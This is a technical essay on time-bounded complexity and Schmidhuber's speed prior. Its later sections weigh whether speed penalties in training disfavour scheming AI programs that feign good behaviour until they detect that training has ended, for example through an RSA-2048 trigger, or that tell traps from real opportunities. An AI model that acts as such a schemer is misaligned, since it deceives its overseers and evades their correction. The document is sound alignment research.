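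*Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (Buono, 2026) applies a measure of the same form to cryptographic keys, where a short description is useless if it takes too long to unpack. The preprint shows that, for any polynomial time limit, there are strings whose near-shortest programs all exceed it. Otherwise one could compute K(x) to within a constant by running every program up to the time limit and taking the length of the shortest one that printed x. That is impossible for the same reason that K is uncomputable.

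### Programs that use random bits

Igor Oliveira introduced rKt in 2019. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021) added rK^t, which is K^t for programs that use random bits. Researchers have used rKt to study whether randomised algorithms can solve more problems when they have more time, a question that is still open in its strongest form.

rK^t requires a single program that works for most random strings, while pK^t allows a different program for each random string, as if whoever compresses x and whoever unpacks it saw the same coin tosses. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira say that pK^t has been particularly useful because of its coding properties and its links to pseudorandomness. They also report that, under standard assumptions about how little randomness speeds up computation, K^t and rK^t differ by only a logarithmic term if K^t is allowed somewhat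 more time.

Levin's 1984 paper already contained a randomised measure, and Bennett suggested an electrical picture of it. Each random string that leads to a solution is a wire whose length is the computation's running time and whose thickness is the string's probability. The wires run in parallel, and the measure is the logarithm of the circuit's resistance. Many long, thin wires can carry as much current as one short, thick one, so many slow or improbable solutions can count as much as one fast, probable one. Schmidhuber's speed prior and its variant S_Kt are also sums over programs, and S_Kt divides each program's weight by its running time, just as a wire's conductance is its thickness divided by its length.

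In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) applies the randomised version of Kt to language models to measure how much a hint contributes to a model's output, such as a proof. He treats the model's thinking as the random bits. The description length of the output is -log2 of the probability that the model gives it after thinking for t tokens, and Pass adds log2 of the compute used for thinking. He takes the smallest total over t for each sampled run of thinking, and then the median over runs.

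The value of a hint is the number of bits by which it lowers this cost. For example, a hint that makes the right output eight times as likely and lets the model think for a quarter as long is worth 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Pass shows that if a hint is worth b bits, reproducing the output without it typically takes 2^b times as many tokens. Under this definition, useless text can also have a high value. If someone appends a random string to a proof and puts the same string in the prompt, the string counts as a valuable hint, so one has to decide carefully what counts as the output.

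### Learning and compression under time limits

Counting runtime removes some convenient properties of K, including symmetry of information. Under K, the complexity of two strings together equals, up to a small error, the complexity of the first plus that of the second given the first, so x contains about as much information about y as y does about x. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ronneburger proved in 2004 that this symmetry fails for Kt, and that a 2026 proof shows the same for rKt. Factoring suggests why, since multiplying primes is easy but recovering them from their product seems hard.

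Hubinger's argument that schemers are shorter assumes a shared world model and compares the goals that different systems add to it. Adding up the complexities of parts in this way is safe under K but not in general under Kt, because running times add but their logarithms do not. If two parts each take a billion steps, their separate time terms add up to about 60 bits, but running one after the other gives a combined time term of only about 31 bits.

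The 2026 survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira connects time-bounded complexity to learning. If an efficient algorithm could take any string x and time limit t and return a number that was at least K(x) and at most slightly more than K^t(x), there would be an efficient way to predict any sequence that a randomised program of s bits generates within t steps. Once the sequence was long enough, the predictions would be close to the true probabilities at nearly every position. The required length grows in proportion to s, but in the proved version, halving the tolerated error multiplies it by about 64. The survey lists reducing this factor to 4 as an open problem.

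The predictor is a version of Solomonoff's with a time limit. Let Q_t(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints x within t steps when its program comes from coin tosses. Given what has happened so far, the predictor draws a continuation from Q_t. The time this takes is exponential in the sequence's computational depth, which is

-log2 Q_t(x) - K(x)

Computational depth, a relative of logical depth, measures how much longer a string's shortest description becomes under a time limit. For a long history, it can be as large as s, which would make the method far too slow. But the same assumption about estimating complexity implies that the depth of a whole sequence is usually not much more than s, however long the sequence is. If the sequence is divided into many blocks, each new block therefore has little depth on average, given the ones before it. This lets the predictor treat the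 older blocks as free background information and condition only on a short recent stretch.

The result depends on an efficient algorithm for estimating K^t, which probably does not exist. If secure one-way functions exist, no algorithm can estimate K^t efficiently in this sense or learn efficiently in the survey's general sense. Machine learning's practical success does not contradict this, because the survey's guarantees cover every function that a circuit of moderate size can compute, and real learning systems lack such guarantees.

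Even if such a predictor could be built, it would not favour the direct program for being faster. Q_t weights programs that finish within the time limit by length alone, so a strategic program that does so keeps the whole advantage of its shorter code.

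## Schmidhuber's speed prior and what has been proved about it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gradually reduces a program's weight as its running time grows, rather than setting a fixed time limit. He proposed it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and published it separately in *The Speed Prior* (2002).

Schmidhuber began with an assumption about where data come from. Solomonoff had assumed only that a computer could calculate the probability of any observation. Schmidhuber assumed that a machine actually generates the data, and that this machine has limited time. Data that take very long to compute should then be rare. The Solomonoff prior does not reflect this, because it ignores running time. Schmidhuber therefore proposed a postulate:

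*The total prior weight of all strings that no program can print within t steps is at most proportional to 1/t.*

This is close to the wording in *The New AI*. The 2000 version measured t by the fastest method of computing all strings side by side, and made the weight proportional to 1/t instead of at most proportional to it. Under either version, the total weight allowed to strings that need more than a billion steps is about a thousandth of that allowed to strings that need more than a million.

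### Sampling from the prior with a coin

Schmidhuber gave a procedure called GUESS that draws strings from his prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run a universal machine. Whenever it asks for the next bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken so far exceeds the budget.

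The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x. In the first step, doubling the computing time halves its probability. The halving in the second step divides the time equally between the programs that continue with a 0 and those that continue with a 1.

Take a program of 10 bits that needs 1,000 steps. The machine halves its budget ten times while reading the program, so the initial budget must be at least 2^20 steps to leave 1,024. This requires the first 19 tosses to be tails, which has probability 2^(-19). The next ten tosses must then spell out the program, which has probability 2^(-10). The program's total probability is therefore 2^(-29).

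Most runs of GUESS end quickly, but the average initial budget is infinite. A budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^(-i), so each value of i adds one step to the average, and i has no upper limit.

Schmidhuber had already used a nearly identical procedure, with a cap on runtime and an assembler-like programming language, to search for programs that set the weights of small neural networks. He reports that on several toy problems these networks generalised from a few examples far better than networks trained by traditional methods. Unlike ordinary training, his procedure drew its hypotheses from something like a speed prior.

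### Why S_Fast counts length twice

The formal definition uses the phases of universal search, in which phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i-|p|) steps. Schmidhuber's prior, which Filan and colleagues call S_Fast, is

S_Fast(x) = sum over i of 2^(-i) × [sum of 2^(-|p|) over programs p that print x in phase i]

A simpler formula follows in three steps:

- A program p that prints x in t steps first succeeds in phase i, where i is |p| + log2 t, rounded up.
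- It succeeds again in every later phase. Its total contribution is therefore 2^(-|p|) × (2^(-i) + 2^(-i-1) + ...), which equals 2^(-|p|) × 2 × 2^(-i).
- Because of the rounding, 2 × 2^(-i) lies between 2^(-|p|)/t and twice that amount.

So, up to a factor of at most 2,

S_Fast(x) = sum of 2^(-2|p|) / t(p,x) over programs p that print x

For the 10-bit program above, this formula gives about 2^(-30), within a factor of 2 of the exact chance.

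Length appears twice because it enters the procedure in two places. A longer program needs more lucky tosses to spell it out, and each bit also halves the time left to run it. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts length once:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^(-|p|) / t(p,x) over programs p that print x

S_Kt is defined to give each program a weight of exactly 2^−(length + log runtime), where length + log runtime is the quantity that Levin complexity minimises. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight under both S_Kt and S_Fast, Schmidhuber's original prior. One extra bit of length halves the weight under S_Kt but divides it by four under S_Fast, so S_Fast penalises running time less, relative to length, than S_Kt does.

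The quantity 2^(-Kt(x)), where Kt is Levin complexity, lies between the two priors up to a factor of 2. The program for x with the lowest total of length and log runtime contributes 2^(-Kt(x)) to S_Kt(x), so S_Kt(x) is at least that large. No program prints x before phase Kt(x), and the phases from then on have a combined weight of at most 2 × 2^(-Kt(x)), so S_Fast(x) is at most that large.

### The 1/t bound

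S_Kt satisfies the postulate. In the proof, a string is hard if no program prints it within t steps. Every extension of a hard string is also hard, because a program that prints the extension prints the string on the way. To avoid counting the same weight twice, the proof uses only the minimal hard strings, which have no shorter hard prefix. Every hard string begins with exactly one of them.

A program that prints a minimal hard string takes more than t steps, so its weight 2^(-|p|)/t(p,x) is less than 2^(-|p|)/t. No program in this group is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality their 2^(-|p|) values sum to at most 1. The total weight of all hard strings is therefore at most 1/t.

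S_Fast satisfies a similar bound, because a string that first appears after phase k gets weight only from later phases, whose total weight is 2^(-k). The postulate therefore does not uniquely determine Schmidhuber's formula, or whether length should count once or twice.

### Programs that fall behind lose their weight

Schmidhuber proved a second property for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues proved it for S_Kt. Suppose some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, for every n, and f(n)/g(n) tends to zero as n grows. Then the share of the weight on programs that need at least g(n) steps to print those symbols also tends to zero.

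Under S_Kt, all the slow programs together weigh at most 1/g(n), again by the Kraft inequality. The program q alone weighs at least 2^(-|q|)/f(n). The ratio of slow to fast weight is therefore at most

2^|q| × f(n) / g(n)

which tends to zero. It may take a very long time to do so. If q is 100 bits long and takes n steps, and the slow programs take n^2 steps, the bound only drops below 1 once the sequence has more than about 10^30 symbols.

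The argument works only if the ratio between the programs' running times keeps growing. A program that is always 1% slower than another, as the strategic program is, keeps a constant share of the weight however long the sequence becomes.

This property also makes the odds between two programs change over time, even if both have predicted every symbol correctly. With an ordinary prior over hypotheses, those odds would stay fixed. Under S_Kt, if two such programs have the same length but one takes n steps to print n symbols and the other n^2, the odds in favour of the faster one are 1,000 to 1 after a thousand symbols and a million to 1 after a million. This is because a program run by GUESS may use up its budget before it prints the right symbols, and the slower program is more likely to do so.

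When Schmidhuber applied the prior to the history of the universe, he concluded from this, oddly, that our history has at most a 50% chance of continuing beyond what the current phase can compute, and that infinite futures have probability zero. He also predicted that apparent randomness in physics, such as the timing of radioactive decay, comes from a short, fast program that somebody might find.

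### How well the two priors predict

Before 2016, the only known guarantee for predictions based on S_Fast assumed that the data came from a similar prior. Schmidhuber argued that S_Fast dominates the distributions produced by less efficient computers, so predictions based on it would do well even if such a computer generated the data. Filan and colleagues gave the first guarantees for a wider class of data and the first bounds on the time needed to compute the two priors. In the table, polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length.

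| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | grow at most with log n | grow at most with log n |
| Divergence from a random source whose probabilities one can estimate in polynomial time | no useful bound | grows at most with log n |
| Time to approximate the weight of any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| The same, for strings along a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
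| One polynomial-time method for all strings | impossible | impossible |

The first row follows from the formulas. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n^2 steps. It prints a million symbols in 10^12 steps, and log2 of 10^12 is about 40. The formulas then limit the total loss to about 1,040 bits under S_Kt and 2,040 bits under S_Fast. Whenever a predictor picks the symbol with more weight and is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the loss. The predictor therefore makes at most about 1,040 errors under S_Kt and 2,040 under S_Fast, compared with at most 1,000 under the Solomonoff prior.

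The limit on errors for the Solomonoff prior stays at 1,000 however long the sequence gets, while the limits for the speed priors rise by two each time the sequence doubles in length. None of these limits restricts when the errors occur.

Random data are harder, because a program that prints a particular random sequence must contain the random choices. Filan and colleagues deal with this by building a decoder that can rebuild a sequence x from about log2(1/μ(x)) bits, where μ(x) is the probability the source gives x. This works if the source's probabilities can be calculated in polynomial time to within a constant factor. The decoder then also runs in polynomial time, and S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by some polynomial in n.

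The divergence D is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), and the polynomial makes it grow no faster than log n. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has expected total loss L, the predictor based on S_Kt loses at most 2D + 2√(L × D) more. For example, a predictor that knows a coin lands heads 70% of the time always guesses heads and makes about 300,000 errors in a million tosses. If D were 50, the predictor based on S_Kt would make at most about 7,850 more, which is fewer than one extra error per hundred tosses.

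The same argument fails for S_Fast, because counting length twice turns μ(x) into μ(x)^2. The divergence bound then includes the entropy of the data, about 0.88 bits per toss for this coin, so it grows in proportion to the number of tosses and is no better than the trivial bound.

This does not prove that S_Fast predicts random data badly, though Filan and colleagues suspect that it does not match S_Kt on such data. A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If programs that decode the tosses with the 70% code dominate the sum, the odds on heads become about 0.49 to 0.09 instead of 0.7 to 0.3. The predictor would still guess heads, but it would always be overconfident, giving heads a probability of about 84%.

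Unlike older methods, S_Kt does not need a time limit set in advance. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk showed how to build a polynomial-time predictor that succeeds on all sources below chosen limits of complexity and computing time. His predictor can fail on a source that needs a slightly higher power of n than the one chosen. S_Kt works for every power of n, but takes far longer to compute.

### How long the priors take to compute

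Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's. One can run the phases of universal search in order, add up the contributions to x, and stop when the remaining phases would add too little to matter at the desired accuracy. For S_Fast, the phases after phase k contribute at most 2^(-k) in total. S_Fast(x) is never much below 2^(-2|x|), because some program contains x and prints it. So about 2|x| phases are enough, plus a few more depending on the accuracy wanted. Phase k takes k × 2^k steps, so the total time is exponential in the length of x.

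S_Kt is much harder to approximate because very long programs can still contribute. There could be 2^(k+1) programs of k+1 bits that each print x in about k+1 steps, and their weights under S_Kt would add up to 1/(k+1). So the weight missed after k phases may shrink only in proportion to 1/k, while S_Kt(x) may be nearly as small as 2^(-|x|). An accurate approximation therefore needs something like 2^|x| phases, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases. For a string of only 20 bits, that means about a million phases, the last of which would take more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

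The search can stop sooner on easy sequences. If a program p prints the first n symbols within f(n) steps, S_Fast of those symbols is at least 2^(-2|p|)/f(n), and about 2|p| + log2 f(n) phases are enough. Predicting the next symbol also requires the weight of the wrong continuation. This weight can't be too small, because a slightly longer program can run p for n symbols and then print the wrong one. The total time is polynomial in n, but it includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^602 for a 1,000-bit program.

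No polynomial-time method can approximate either prior on all strings. The proof resembles Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could estimate S_Kt to within 10%. We could then build a sequence by using the algorithm at each step to find the symbol with less weight and appending that symbol. Some program p of fixed length would print the first n symbols in time polynomial in n, so the total loss of S_Kt on them would be at most |p| plus a multiple of log n.

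But we always added the symbol with the lower estimate. Since the estimates are within 10% of the true weights, the probability of each of these symbols under S_Kt was at most 0.55, and the loss on each was at least 0.86 bits. The total loss is therefore at least 0.86n, which contradicts the limit once n is large. The same proof works for S_Fast, with 2|p| in place of |p|, and for any margin of error below 100%. (At 100%, an estimate of zero would always be within the margin.) Filan and colleagues observe that each speed prior, like Solomonoff's prior, predicts a certain class of sequences well and for that reason does not belong to the class.

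### What is still open

The main questions Filan and colleagues left open were whether S_Fast predicts random sources well, whether tighter loss bounds are possible, and how to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds on computing time. They also suggested a more general prior that averages over probability distributions directly and discounts each by its computing time. Their loss bounds would extend to it, but they had no estimate of how long it would take to compute.

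Filan and colleagues' paper has had little follow-up. Its record at the Australian National University lists six citations in the Scopus database. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) is the closest later work. Catt and Hutter studied a cut-down speed prior that, for a string of n bits, includes only programs of exactly n bits and only the first n^2 phases. An ordinary computer needs about n^4 × 2^n steps to calculate it, and they designed a quantum algorithm that needs about n^4 × 2^(n/2).

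They also tried for an exponential improvement, but the weights can be so small that a quantum computer would need an exponential number of trials to measure them. They proved that the cut-down problem belongs to #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions, and conjectured that it is among the hardest in that class. They could not guarantee that the cut-down version approaches the full prior. The questions from 2016 still appear to be open.

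### Two meanings of "speed prior"

Since about 2018, writers on AI safety have used "speed prior" for almost any penalty on computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists penalties on a program's average or maximum number of steps and on a circuit's size or depth. It also includes penalties that a developer might add to a training objective, such as one on the average number of activations a network uses per task. In *Deception I ain't got time for that*, Paul Colognese defines any training process that favours fast programs as having a speed prior. It is clearer to keep the name for S_Fast and S_Kt and to call the others speed penalties.

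The wider usage matters because a claim can be true of one sense of "speed prior" and unproved or false of the other. The loss bounds, the 1/t bound and the computing times are all results about S_Fast and S_Kt. They do not carry over to a penalty on a network's depth, and showing that such a penalty discourages scheming would show nothing about Schmidhuber's prior.

Some speed penalties do not define a prior. If each program were weighted by 1/t alone, where t is its number of steps, the weights would add up to infinity, since there can be about 2^n programs of n bits that finish within roughly n steps. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes this problem for penalties on both average and maximum step counts, which must also penalise program length.

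The two meanings also favour different programs. That post's main conjecture is that the fastest program for a task that does not require deception will not be deceptive, but S_Fast and S_Kt do not select the fastest program. A large lookup table may answer faster than any program that works out its answers, but both priors give it a tiny weight because it is so long. Even if the conjecture is right, S_Kt may not favour an honest program over a slightly shorter deceptive one.

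Other posts don't specify how heavy the time penalty is. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* draws its conclusion for a "sufficient" combination of penalties on running time and program length, so a reader can make the time penalty as heavy as the argument requires. Schmidhuber's formula and the variant S_Kt instead fix how much running time counts the same as one bit of program length.

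## How many bits a slower program pays

S_Fast and S_Kt penalise running time by a definite amount, so we can calculate what they imply for the running example and compare them with the other measures. In that example, the direct program takes 10^9 steps on each input and the strategic program takes 1% more. Each entry gives the favoured program and its odds.

| Measure | Strategic program 20 bits shorter (base case) | Equal length | Strategic program 20 bits longer | Slowdown that cancels a 20-bit saving |
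|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (Solomonoff prior) | strategic, 1,048,576 to 1 | even | direct, 1,048,576 to 1 | none is enough |
| Kt and S_Kt | strategic, 1,038,194 to 1 | direct, 1.01 to 1 | direct, 1,059,062 to 1 | about a million times |
| S_Fast | strategic, 1.09 × 10^12 to 1 | direct, 1.01 to 1 | direct, 1.11 × 10^12 to 1 | about 10^12 times |
| K^t, limit of 2 × 10^9 steps | strategic, 1,048,576 to 1 | even | direct, 1,048,576 to 1 | 2 times |
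| K^t, limit of 1.005 × 10^9 steps | only direct qualifies | only direct qualifies | only direct qualifies | 1.005 times |
| KT | direct, 2^9,999,980 to 1 | direct, 2^10,000,000 to 1 | direct, 2^10,000,020 to 1 | 20 extra steps |

Under Kt and S_Kt, a 1% slowdown adds a penalty of 0.014 bits, which barely reduces the strategic program's 20-bit advantage in length. In general, a program that is d bits shorter keeps its advantage until it is 2^d times slower. S_Fast counts the difference in length twice, so the break-even slowdown is 2^(2d). If the direct program took one second, the strategic program could take 12 days under S_Kt, or about 35,000 years under S_Fast, before the odds became even. With Carlsmith's upper figure of 50 bits, the break-even slowdowns would be about 10^15 and 10^30.

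Program lengths differ by whole bits. Under S_Kt, a slowdown of less than a factor of two can therefore settle the matter only if the two programs are exactly equally long. Even then, a 1% difference gives the direct program just 50.2% of their combined weight, and a second strategic program of the same length with a different goal would tip the balance the other way. Under the exact definition of S_Fast, which runs programs in phases, the direct program lacks even that advantage. Both equally long programs first finish in phase 10,050, so they get the same weight. (The 1.01 in the table comes from the simplified formula.)

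K^t excludes any program that runs longer than t steps and does not penalise the others for their running time. It therefore excludes the strategic program and keeps the direct one only if t falls between their running times. To set such a limit, a developer would have to know the direct program's running time to within 1%.

KT adds one bit for each step a program runs, so the strategic program's 10^7 extra steps add 10^7 bits, far more than it could plausibly save by being shorter.

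### More data does not raise the charge

Under a logarithmic time penalty, the difference between two programs' penalties depends only on the ratio of their running times. After n inputs, the direct program has taken n × 10^9 steps and the strategic program n × 1.01 × 10^9. The strategic program's extra penalty is therefore log2(1.01), or about 0.014 bits in total, however many inputs it processes.

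A loss of accuracy, by contrast, adds up with each input. If the direct program gave each correct answer 1.01 times as much probability as the strategic program did, the strategic program would lose 0.014 bits of its 20-bit advantage on every input, and all of it after about 1,400 inputs.

The time penalty keeps growing only if a program becomes ever slower relative to the direct program, which is the case Filan and colleagues' proof covers. Suppose that before each answer the strategic program rechecked every earlier input for signs that training had ended, using 10^7 steps per earlier input. After n inputs, it would have taken about 1 + n/200 times as long as the direct program. This slowdown would cancel its 20-bit advantage after about 210 million inputs.

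### Storing an answer or searching for it

A strategic program is shorter than a direct one because it works out what the direct program stores. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) that a penalty of one bit per doubling of running time removes this advantage. He was concerned with "optimization daemons", which are agents with their own goals that a search over programs selects because they solve the problem.

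The argument assumes that an agent can be intelligent only through brute-force search or through built-in knowledge that shortens the search. Finding an unknown answer of b bits by trying all the possibilities takes about 2^b steps, which adds a penalty of b bits. A program that contains the answer is b bits longer, so its penalty is the same. If k bits of built-in knowledge shorten the search to 2^(b-k) steps, the total penalty is still k + (b - k) = b bits. An agent that finds the answer is therefore at most as probable as a program that contains it.

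Demski called the argument "very fake" and doubted its main assumption. One reply gave the counterexample of solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, where each unknown is 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes up to 2^1,000 steps, which adds a penalty of 1,000 bits, the same as storing the solution. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes roughly 10^9 steps, so its penalty is about 30 bits plus the length of a short program. The commenter thought the assumption more plausible for problems with no such shortcut. But if intelligence were like that, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and there would be no better way to build one than brute force.

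Demski's balance also depends on exactly how heavily the prior penalises time. Schmidhuber's original prior, S_Fast, penalises storing b bits by 2b bits and searching for them by only b, so it favours the search.

Even under S_Kt, the time penalty cancels the bits saved by searching only if the search takes up most of the running time. Suppose the strategic program recovers its missing 20 bits by brute force, at ten steps per guess. This takes about 10^7 steps, its whole overhead in the running example. The penalty for those steps would exceed 20 bits if the search ran alone, but they add only 1% to a computation of 10^9 steps, which raises the penalty by 0.014 bits. A program that already runs for 10^9 steps could try a hundred million possibilities at ten steps each, doubling its running time, which would add one bit to its penalty. The longer the main task takes, the smaller the penalty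 for a given amount of strategic reasoning.

### What very long computations cost

The penalty grows with the logarithm of the running time, so it stays small even for enormous computations. A program that runs for 10^120 steps is penalised by 120 × log2(10), or about 399 bits, which is 50 bytes. For comparison, a billion computers that each performed 10^18 steps per second would have completed about 10^45 steps since the Big Bang. One commenter on Demski's post, who counted every neuron firing as a step, estimated the running time of all humanity at about 10^36 steps, which gives a penalty of about 120 bits.

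A logarithmic penalty on running time may therefore do less than Mark Xu hoped against malign programs that simulate whole universes. Only the difference between their penalty and that of competing programs matters. An honest program that simulates our own universe from its beginning also runs for a very long time, so most of the penalty cancels.

An honest program that predicts in 10^12 steps would have a speed penalty of about 40 bits, which is 359 bits less than the penalty for the simulation that runs for 10^120 steps. Under S_Kt, it therefore gets more weight than the simulation only if it is less than 359 bits longer, and under S_Fast only if it is less than about 180 bits longer. Xu estimates that there are at least a million bytes of observations, and 359 bits is about 0.0045% of a million bytes. A fast predictor would therefore get less weight than the simulation if it compressed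 the observations 0.005% less well.

### How much weight to put on time

S_Kt's penalty on running time is too small to offset a strategic program's advantage from being shorter, and a larger penalty might do better. But a prior can't penalise time alone. Instructions that never run make a program longer but no slower, so infinitely many programs can share a running time, and weights based only on time would add up to infinity.

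On a machine that reads its program one bit per step, at most about 2^t programs finish within t steps, and giving a program that takes t steps a weight of 2^(-t) would produce a finite total. This weight penalises time as steeply as KT, which adds one bit per step, and it favours programs that store their answers. Suppose the training data consists of a million inputs, and a lookup table needs 200 bits for each input and its answer. The table is 2 × 10^8 bits long and can find an answer in perhaps 2,000 steps. The direct program takes 10^9 steps, so the table beats it under KT by about 800 million bits. KT is the measure that most reliably favours the direct program over the strategic one, but it favours the lookup table over both, and the table has no answer for any new input.

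Between these extremes is a family of priors that keep length as a cost:

cost = length + λ × log2(runtime)

λ is the penalty, in bits, for each doubling of a program's running time. The Solomonoff prior sets λ to 0 and S_Kt sets it to 1. S_Fast ranks individual programs in the same order as λ = 1/2 would. The weights have a finite total for any λ of 0 or more, so requiring a finite total does not determine λ.

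In the base case, the direct program beats the scheming one only if λ is above about 1,400. If the extra reasoning takes 0.1% more time instead of 1%, the threshold rises to about 14,000. The lookup table overtakes the direct program only when λ reaches about 10 million. With these invented figures, the direct program beats the other two over a wide range of λ. But the lower end of that range depends on how much length scheming saves and how much time it takes, and nobody has measured either.

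In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argues that several arguments for speed priors establish only that some speed prior would favour the right program, which helps little if nobody knows how to find that prior. He also warns that a heavy penalty on running time harms generalisation long before it turns the program into a lookup table. For example, a learner might have to model spheres bouncing inside a cube, where most spheres in training collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres. A faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres start mixing.

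With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs. If each sphere has six neighbours, only 300 pairs need checking, so the shortcut could make the program up to 16.5 times faster. Under S_Kt that speedup saves about 4 bits, probably fewer than the extra code adds. If λ is 1,400, it saves more than 5,600 bits. A speed penalty heavy enough to remove 1% of strategic reasoning would also favour any such shortcut. Hubinger notes that this may matter less if the training data is diverse, since enough examples of mixing would rule the shortcut out.

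Hubinger also looks for real-world evidence about the right balance. Quantum mechanics is short to state and very slow to simulate, which favours a prior that mostly ignores time. Brains have a great deal of memory and slow step-by-step computation, so a prior that penalised time heavily might predict people better. Neither observation determines a value for λ. He thinks counting logic gates might avoid the problem, since a gate count already penalises length and needs no such weight.

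### Combining speed and simplicity against schemers

Yonadav Shavit argues in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) that a suitable balance exists and that developers could find it by training. He compares three simplified programs:

- The fast honest program stores a procedure for working out what the current task rewards, and then plans to achieve it.
- The fast deceptive program stores that procedure too, along with a goal of its own and a test for whether training is over. The test could be whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too hard to factor today.
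- The simple deceptive program stores only its own goal and a way of relating the current task to the outside world. In every episode it has to work out again that it should do well, and what doing well means.

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the fast honest one, so any combination of length and time penalties counts against it. The simple deceptive program corresponds to the strategic program in the base case. It may be shorter than the honest program, but it is slower, so the result depends on how many bits of length the prior treats as equivalent to a given slowdown.

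Shavit suspects that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider other candidates before it finds the right one. His evidence is that chess programmers have kept finding better heuristics, and matching a few years of their improvements takes an exponential increase in computing power. Knowledge can therefore replace a great deal of computation. But under S_Kt, an exponential increase in computation adds only a linear number of bits. A thousandfold speedup saves about ten bits, and a good chess heuristic may take many more than that to write down. The chess evidence therefore favours storage only under a prior that penalises time more heavily than S_Kt does.

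Shavit also proposes a way to set the speed penalty in practice. A developer trains a network that can run several times before it acts, allowing very few runs at first and slowly raising the limit until performance is good enough. At each stage, training should find the simplest program that works within the limit. If the honest program is faster, it should be the first to succeed.

This amounts to using K^t with a rising limit, so it has the same problem as the K^t rows in the table. The limit has to fall between the two running times. If those times differ by 1% and the developer raises the limit in steps of 10% of the direct program's running time, a limit falls between them only about one time in ten. Otherwise both programs first fit within the limit at the same stage, and the shorter one has the advantage. Shavit writes that the method requires the honest program to be strictly faster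 and calls the size of the gap an important quantity to investigate.

A commenter questioned whether there would be a gap at all, since a capable system may work out what people want in the ordinary course of planning, and a schemer could then get that knowledge with almost no extra work. Shavit answered that an honest program could use the same knowledge, with the goal of finding out what the environment wants and doing it. He thinks this is simpler than wanting something else and reasoning from there to the same behaviour. The commenter replied that "I want X" is a shorter goal even in English. If Shavit is right, the honest program is at most slightly longer than the schemer, which is the equal-length case in the table or better. The direct program then wins under any positive penalty on time, though under S_Kt's penalty it wins by only 1%.

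Hubinger had already objected to this kind of argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He argues that once length counts as well as time, it is hard to know whether the honest program saves enough time to offset the extra bits it needs. He makes the same criticism of a proposal for getting AI systems to report what they know. A system that answers from its own knowledge and one that predicts what a human would say can give the same answers wherever humans can check. Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra hoped that penalising computation would count against the system that predicts human answers, because it has to work through a human's whole picture of the world for each question. Hubinger replies that the system that answers from its own knowledge could be so much longer that the time it saves would not offset the extra length.

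Hubinger's objection about memory is easier to quantify. If the strategic program works out the trainers' objective once and remembers it, it takes the 10^7 extra steps only once, not on every input. After a thousand inputs the overhead is 0.001%, and the S_Kt penalty for it is about 0.000014 bits. Shavit accepts this and thinks speed priors stop making sense for networks that carry memory from one episode to the next, so he recommends avoiding such memory. Hubinger's remaining objection is that a learned program may itself search for programs, and its search need not favour fast ones.

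Carlsmith points out that storing the conclusion in the weights is risky for the schemer. Training might keep the conclusion, because it produces the good behaviour, but remove the goal that led to it, leaving a system that simply behaves well.

Shavit also says his claim does not cover a system that acquires a bad goal early in training and then protects it, or one that openly pursues a simple goal that matches the right one only in training.

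### Comparing shares of a budget

Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion as Shavit, more tentatively, by comparing percentages. He estimates that deciding to play along takes 0.1% of the computation, assuming at least ten steps in a network that performs fewer than 10,000 in sequence for each input. His upper estimate for storing a concept such as honesty is 0.0001% of the parameters. He thinks it would be strange if saving 0.0001% of the parameters outweighed losing 0.1% of the computation.

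This comparison treats a 1% difference in program length as about equivalent to a 1% difference in running time. It therefore favours the direct program in the running example, because the strategic program is 0.2% shorter but takes 1% longer to run. For programs 10,000 bits long, a 1% difference in running time would be equivalent to about 100 bits of length, some 7,000 times as many as under S_Kt.

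Under S_Kt, Carlsmith's own figures lead to the opposite conclusion. He allows a million parameters for a concept, which add a million bits at one bit each, while 0.1% more computation adds 0.0014 bits. Even if a schemer spent 99% of its computation on telling real opportunities from traps, making it 100 times slower, S_Kt would penalise it by less than seven bits.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training penalises computation in proportion to its share of a budget or to its logarithm. The budget view has some appeal for real networks, because computation they spend on scheming can't be used to earn reward. But it requires training to be sensitive to differences of 0.1%, and Carlsmith concedes that both effects could easily be negligible next to other factors, such as how much written reasoning a model is allowed or how early its developers stop training.

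Developers can also increase the speed penalty on a schemer. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure and limiting their computation, which penalises extra time more heavily, and setting more sophisticated traps, which increases the time a schemer needs. He notes that these measures could make the models less capable.

### A prior that charges for memory

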